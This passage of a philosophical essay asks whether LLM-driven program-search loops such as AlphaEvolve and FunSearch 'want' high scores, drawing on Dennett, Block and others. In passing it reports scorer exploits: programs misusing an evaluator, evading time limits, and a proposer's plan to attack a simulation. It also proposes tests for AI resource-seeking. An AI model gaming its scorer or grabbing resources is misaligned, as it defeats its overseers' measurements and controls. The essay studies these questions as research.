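However, the models did not do what a forecaster would expect of ideal score-seekers, which is to use every round and finish with their best version. Only two of the nine used all 20 rounds. Huang and colleagues say that most of the others stopped early because of invalid code or unproductive reasoning, and that some models found good designs quickly and then made them worse. Using every round didn't guarantee a higher score either. Kimi K2.7 Code used all 20 and scored 38.7, while Qwen3.7-Max stopped after 15 and scored 41.5.

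Huang and colleagues criticise GPT-5.6 Sol for lacking the persistence of human engineers, but by their figures it was one of the two models that used every round. They ran each model once and never hid the scores. Their setup has no selection rule to switch off, so the four-condition experiment would reduce to comparing runs where the model sees the scores and is asked to raise them with runs where it gets neither the scores nor the request.

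## What does successful prediction entitle us to conclude?

All nine models in the harness experiment by Huang and colleagues raised their scores, as we would predict if we assumed they wanted high scores. The same kind of prediction works for lightning. Dennett recalls an electrician explaining how to protect an underground water pump. The electrician said that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground, but sometimes takes a second-best path by mistake. The advice is useful, but few people would conclude from it that lightning has desires.

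Someone who says that a search loop wants a high score may mean only what the electrician meant, or much more. The table lists five possible conclusions, from weakest to strongest.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| "It wants a high score" is a useful shorthand | People who use the phrase forecast or design better than they did without it | They do just as well when they know only the selection rule |
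| The phrase captures a real regularity | Forecasts made before the runs describe the results more briefly than a plain list | The forecasts do no better than chance |
| The loop would still pursue the score if the scorer or the obstacles changed | Runs with a new scorer, or with the usual route blocked | The loop carries on as before, or stops improving |
| Some component represents the score | An internal state that tracks the expected score and affects the edits | The edits stay the same when researchers alter that state |
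| Something desires score beyond the task | Attempts to gain score or resources where the task gives no reason to | Such attempts appear only where they raise the task's own score or the prompt asks for them |

Evidence for a weaker conclusion doesn't establish a stronger one. A stronger conclusion can also be true when a weaker one is false. For example, a proposer could represent the score accurately in a loop too weak to raise it.

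### When is a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives a test for whether a description captures a real regularity. His example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, which produces five black squares. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. We could instead state the rule and list the exceptions. If nine dots are the wrong colour and each takes about ten bits to identify, the exceptions take only about 90 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

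The description has to belong to a system that can describe any picture. Someone could name one picture "F" and send just that letter, but giving every possible picture of 900 dots its own name would require names about 900 bits long.

We can apply this test to forecasts because a forecast that assigns probability p to an outcome can be used as a code that records that outcome in log₂(1/p) bits. A better logarithmic score therefore means a shorter description. In the earlier example of two loopholes, A scores 1.00 but is rare, and B scores 0.60 but is common. The next table gives the average number of bits needed to record whether each of 1,000 runs ended with A, B or neither.

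| Description | 1,000 proposals per run | 1,000,000 proposals per run |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 1,585 | 1,585 |
| Goal description, uniform p0, β = 10 | 5,740 | 27 |
| Mechanistic account | 81 | 1 |

The formulas also take some bits to write down, but only once. With a million proposals per run, the goal description makes the record far shorter, so it captures a real pattern. With a thousand, it makes the record more than three times as long as the plain list. Using the best β for that budget (0.43) would save 22 bits, which is probably less than the formula itself takes. So whether the pattern is real depends on the budget, as the accuracy of the forecast did.

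The mechanistic account gives the shorter record in both columns. Dennett wouldn't conclude from this that the goal description is false. He imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found further order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work harder for each prediction. Jones can argue that his pattern must be real because he is getting rich too. Someone who bets using the goal description would be in Jones's position at a million proposals, but would go broke at a thousand.

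Complete knowledge of the mechanism doesn't rule out a real pattern either. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is switched on or stays on, and any other cell is switched off or stays off. Applying this rule predicts every future state perfectly. Yet someone could in principle build a computer out of these cells that plays chess. An observer who recognised the chess player could predict its likely next move by looking for a good one, without calculating the state of trillions of cells. So a critic of the goal description has to show that it saves too little work or makes too many errors, not just that the loop's selection rule is public.

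Martínez and a co-author later based the test on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data when given certain other information. For a loop, that information could include the scorer. Both forecasters have the scorer's code, so describing it should not add to the program length for either one.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter condition, using the example of an animal that seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensations. There may be no single chemical mechanism that covers just those behaviours, so saying that the animal wants food unites facts that a physiologist would have to explain separately. In a simple search loop, a single selection rule covers every choice of parent, so "wants" unites nothing that the rule doesn't. AgentDiscover's database searches, trial runs and abandoned ideas have no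 such rule in common, so attributing a goal to it might be the shortest way to connect them.

### Why some goal always fits

A goal that merely fits a system's past behaviour is much weaker evidence than one that lets us describe that behaviour more briefly. McGregor and colleagues show why with a construction that works for any deterministic system, such as a search loop whose components all start from fixed random seeds.

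They begin with a description of what the system would do after every possible sequence of inputs. They then imagine an environment that receives the system's actions and sends it inputs. The environment also keeps a record, hidden from the system, of whether the system has succeeded. Behaviour is optimal if no other behaviour has a higher chance of succeeding at least once.

This imagined environment represents both the system's goal and the world the system supposedly believes it is in, which need not resemble the real one. We can therefore choose an environment where success is possible, but a single departure from the system's actual behaviour rules it out permanently. The actual behaviour is then the only optimal behaviour, so we can describe the system as a perfectly rational agent that believes any other action would be disastrous.

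If we put a system that acts at random in an environment where every action achieves a goal, its behaviour is optimal for that goal, but the goal does not explain what the system does.

Such a fit means little. The cache-eviction loop never tried the three better signals, yet under this construction we could still describe it as a perfect planner that believed using any of them would permanently ruin its chances.

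Requiring the beliefs to change sensibly over time doesn't exclude such stories, including the one about disaster. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a system is optimal for an imagined environment now, its later behaviour is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update resembles ordinary learning from evidence, except that the system also assumes it has not succeeded yet. This assumption is reasonable for an agent that needs only one success, because if it has already succeeded, nothing it does now matters.

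McGregor and colleagues think their result challenges attempts to detect agents from behaviour, such as the calculation by Orseau and colleagues. They acknowledge that their framework can't yet rank the descriptions it permits, although Dennett's idea depends on some being much more useful than others. They suspect the solution involves limits on what an agent can remember or compute.

Dennett's test for real patterns, which requires a description shorter than a full listing of the data, already excludes the story about disaster. Suppose a loop makes 500 edits and has 1,000 options each time. Stating the goal "make exactly these edits" takes about 4,980 bits, as many as listing the edits. The goal "increase the sum of the radii" takes a few words and applies to every run on the task.

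Requiring predictions in advance also rules out this construction, which starts from complete knowledge of what the system would do in every situation and so leaves nothing to predict. A forecaster who has to commit before the run doesn't have that knowledge, so they can't write the disaster story in time to use it for a prediction.

### Is goal-directedness only a matter of fit?

Rajcic and Søgaard think that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because measures such as MEG show only how well a model fits a system. In one example, a black hole replaces the mouse's cheese. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it goes, so a mouse that wants to get there behaves just like one that wanders at random. Whether the mouse counts as goal-directed may then depend on how the modeller defines its choices and their outcomes.

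Similarly, every candidate in the cache search failed the first quality test, so there were no survivors from which to tell whether the loop was pursuing a high score. Changing the test would have changed what a measure of the loop's goal-directedness could detect.

A defender of the goal description can accept that fit is a relation without accepting that it is subjective. Whether a key opens a lock depends on both the key and the lock, but not on anyone's opinion. If a forecaster states the goal, the possible outcomes and the value of β before the run, anyone can check how many bits the forecast saved. Requiring simplicity limits how elaborate the goal can be, and stating the goal in advance stops the forecaster from adjusting it to the result.

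This reply doesn't show that a system has only one correct goal. We might predict FunSearch's behavior well by assuming that its goal is "high scores" or that its goal is "high scores from short programs." The number of bits also depends on the description language, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that simplicity can't separate preferences from planning ability still applies. Dennett accepts this kind of indeterminacy. In *Real Patterns*, he argues that two interpretations of one person could both predict well in the long run but disagree about important cases, with no deeper fact to decide between them.

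Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to treat such measures as useful tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings. That may be enough for predicting what a search loop will do, but it isn't enough to establish whether the loop had the goal before anyone chose a way to model it.

### Steering around obstacles

A regularity in past runs may disappear when conditions change. Lancaster University's page *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett as saying that the patterns we describe with beliefs and desires impose themselves "with great vigor", absorbing all sorts of physical disturbances. If a road is closed, Mrs Gardner's husband will probably still get home with the wine. Evidence that a loop pursues its score in this sense has to come from runs in which something obstructs it.

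In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's account, behaviour is "wantlike" when it robustly steers towards a particular outcome. *The Road to Wanting*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts an ordinary rock, which rolls down a mountain until something stops it, with an object that keeps changing course to avoid getting stuck in high ravines. They would say that the second object behaves as if it wants to reach the bottom. A thermostat already does a little of this steering, since it keeps a house within a narrow range of temperatures in many kinds of weather.

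A thermostat can't learn. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater for ever without detecting the fault. Yudkowsky and Soares find more flexible behaviour in some digger wasps. A digger wasp leaves a cricket at the entrance of its burrow while it checks inside. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported that whenever he moved the cricket away, one wasp dragged it back and checked the burrow again, forty times in a row. In another colony, a wasp took the cricket straight inside after two or three repetitions. The second wasp behaved as if it had learned from failure, though Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it may only have been following a slightly less rigid set of rules.

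They argue that evolution keeps producing wantlike behaviour because an animal that predicts consequences and searches for a plan can overcome more obstacles than one that follows a fixed recipe. Similarly, a driver with a map can reach more places than one who has memorised a list of turns. This claim doesn't depend on whether the animal feels a desire, so doubts about a machine's inner life don't refute it.

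A simple search loop with a fixed scorer easily meets the thermostat's standard, since it can produce hundreds of bad programs and still continue from good ones. It is less impressive at getting out of ravines. AlphaEvolve found a way around its failed questions in the puzzle with the three guards, but needed hints to get beyond the simple Hardy–Littlewood construction. Some of the steering also comes from the engineers, who gave FunSearch island restarts because they foresaw that the search would get stuck.

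Simple loops do even worse by the standard of the wasps. The loops that Pelleriti and colleagues studied kept restoring lines they had deleted, much as Fabre's first wasp kept rechecking her burrow. AgentDiscover keeps written lessons, so it is closer to the second wasp.

The fixed scorer also limits how much selection favors programs that behave as if they want high scores. If the task is always to pack 26 circles in the same square, a program that returns 26 good hard-coded positions scores as well as one that can find them, so selection doesn't favor flexibility. It would clearly favor programs that could adapt if the scorer used a different container each time. AlphaEvolve's search mode provides some of this variety, because the programs' starting point changes during the run.

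An obstacle test could build on OpenEvolve's run on the 26 circles, where the final program relied on an optimiser from a public software library. Researchers could block such libraries in half of a new set of runs. A forecaster who expects the loop to steer around obstacles would predict that it writes its own optimiser and recovers most of the lost score. The mechanistic forecaster would first sample how often the proposer writes one. Even if the loop recovered the score, the result wouldn't show which part of the loop did the steering. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against confusing such levels. Their example is the chess computer Deep Blue, which searched for chess moves while its engineers wanted scientific fame.

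### Behaviour without thought

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that seems to pass every such test without any thought. A large team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always responds sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats this after every reply. The machine can respond sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because it only looks up what the programmers wrote.

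Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He argues that some methods, such as looking up every answer, aren't enough. But the processing doesn't have to be like a human's, and he would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds used very different methods.

We can't answer this objection by testing a system under changed conditions, because the list already contains a response for every condition. The test for real patterns doesn't help either, because the machine's conversation would contain the same patterns as an intelligent person's, and the same short description would fit both.

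Block reports Dennett's reply that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion, where each further step multiplies the resources needed. The list fails this condition. By Block's rough figures, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) describes a calculation showing that, given the physical limits on storing and sending information, a machine with memorised answers could pass such a test for only a few seconds.

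Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He adds that Dennett's condition concerns how the machine works inside, so anyone who adopts it has already conceded that behaviour alone doesn't settle the matter. Block seems right about the concept, but Dennett's reply is stronger as a point about evidence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so no real proposer can store an answer to each. If a proposer responds well to prompts unlike any it has encountered, we have good reason to think that it does more than look up answers.

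That reasoning doesn't rule out memorisation in a particular run. Block describes a man who seems to play brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once but only passes each one's moves to the other. AlphaEvolve produced a bell curve almost immediately, and that answer may likewise have come largely from mathematicians whose results were in the training data.

Block uses his machine to argue about intelligence, and he thinks older arguments already show that a desire is more than a tendency to behave in a certain way. What a desire leads someone to do depends on their beliefs and other desires. Someone who wants an ice cream won't take one if they believe it is axle grease, and someone who doesn't want one may take it to be polite. A proposer's high-scoring edit could likewise come from an aim to score well, an aim to follow the prompt, or a habit of writing good code.

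### What would an internal representation show?

In one sense, every search loop represents its score, because the archive stores it as a number. The stronger claim is that the proposer has an internal state that tracks how well a draft will score and helps determine what it writes. Researchers could test this by finding a pattern of activity in the model that predicts its drafts' scores, then altering that pattern to see whether the model's edits change. The second step is necessary because a model might represent a score without using it. The proposer in *DeltaEvolve* did about as well without seeing scores, which is a reason to doubt the stronger claim for simple loops.

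Rajcic and Søgaard ran a related experiment on much simpler systems. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

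This result doesn't justify a general conclusion about language models. Sorting points into two groups is a very minimal example of a goal, and the classifiers may have been unable to decode the weights. Studying a model's activity while it compares two drafts could reveal something that studying its weights would miss. But Rajcic and Søgaard also raise a problem that better tools wouldn't solve. A mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. Similarly, a proposer could raise the score by tracking something that usually accompanies high scores, such as tidy code.

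Dennett would not be troubled if researchers found no representation of the score. In *Real Patterns*, he compares rules of thought to the principles of aerodynamics, which shape a bird's wing without being written anywhere in it. Selection can produce behaviour that fits a rule even if nothing consults it. This describes a search loop well, so a real pattern in the loop's behaviour is poor evidence for a representation inside it.

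Dennett does allow internal evidence to count. In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) imagines a woman, Eve, saying she suddenly realised that she was not alone in the house. Evidence of a brain event at that moment with roughly the content "Who's there?" would support her report. He compares this to confirming a motive of the CIA or IBM by finding matching beliefs and intentions among their employees. By this standard, a proposer's written plan to attack the simulation supports the claim that the proposer was trying to raise the score, but a careless deletion with no such plan does not.

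### Score beyond the task

Successfully predicting the loop's edits on one task doesn't show that it wants high scores in general, because a system that wanted a high score only on that task would usually make the same edits. The broader desire might also lead a system to try to get more computing power, preserve its archive or influence which tasks it received next.

Two exploits show that a loop can favour programs that seize resources, but they don't show that anything in the loop wants resources for a purpose other than the score. The CloudCast programs that tried to use the evaluator come closer than most exploits to showing this, but the extra tests helped with the score they were already receiving, so selection by that score would favour them. The same is true of a circle-packing program that evades its time limit to search for longer.

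A better test would offer resources that can't improve the current score. For example, a coding agent could have access to a setting that gives more computing time to future runs on unrelated tasks but slightly lowers the current score. Selection by score would work against any program that used the setting. If agents still changed the setting often, without instructions to plan ahead, the cause would have to be in the proposer. The researchers would also need a similar setting with no effect on resources, because an agent that changes every setting it finds may only be exploring.

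Even a positive result would leave other explanations open. The proposer might have learned from human text that extra computing time is good to have, or might infer that its users would want it. Researchers would need to find the same preference across different tasks, prompts and kinds of resource before "it desires score" became the simplest description.

### Acting without ascribing a desire

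A designer can repair a scorer without settling any of this. Suppose an extra check takes ten minutes to write and an exploit would waste a three-day run. If the check would reliably stop the exploit, writing it saves time on average whenever the chance of the exploit is above about one in 430. If the chance is one in 100, the designer should write the check while still expecting that the exploit won't happen.

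The electrician's advice has the same structure. People can use it to decide where to put the protection, and it would be no better if lightning really had desires. The harm an error could do is a reason to follow such advice, but to believe there is a desire, we need evidence that favours it over the other explanations.

Repairing the scorer stops an exploit whether the proposer planned it or selection kept an accident, but some other measures depend on which explanation is right. Adding "do not exploit the scorer" to the prompt can help only if the proposer responds to such instructions, and FunSearch's model, which mainly continues a pattern, might not. A designer who attributed every exploit to a scheming proposer could also spend days rewriting prompts when the remedy was to restore a missing five-character slice.

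Stronger precautions can also be reasonable when the evidence is weak. If a coding agent could reach other computers, a small chance that it would try to gain resources might justify restricting its access. The designer can take that precaution without claiming that the agent desires resources. A year without an attempt wouldn't show that the agent lacks the desire, since the restriction may have removed the opportunity.

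For some loops, there may be no further fact about whether they "really" want a high score. Arguing about consciousness, Dennett recalls his story of a people who believe in "fatigues" and ask visiting scientists where a fatigue goes when a person sleeps. The scientists can explain tiredness completely without finding anything in the body that deserves to be called a fatigue. Similarly, if researchers knew a loop's selection rule, its proposer's tendencies and its response to every change of scorer, they might have nothing left to discover and would only have to decide how to use the word "want". Block would disagree if the internal processing were still unknown, because he thinks that processing is what distinguishes a thinking system from a lookup table.
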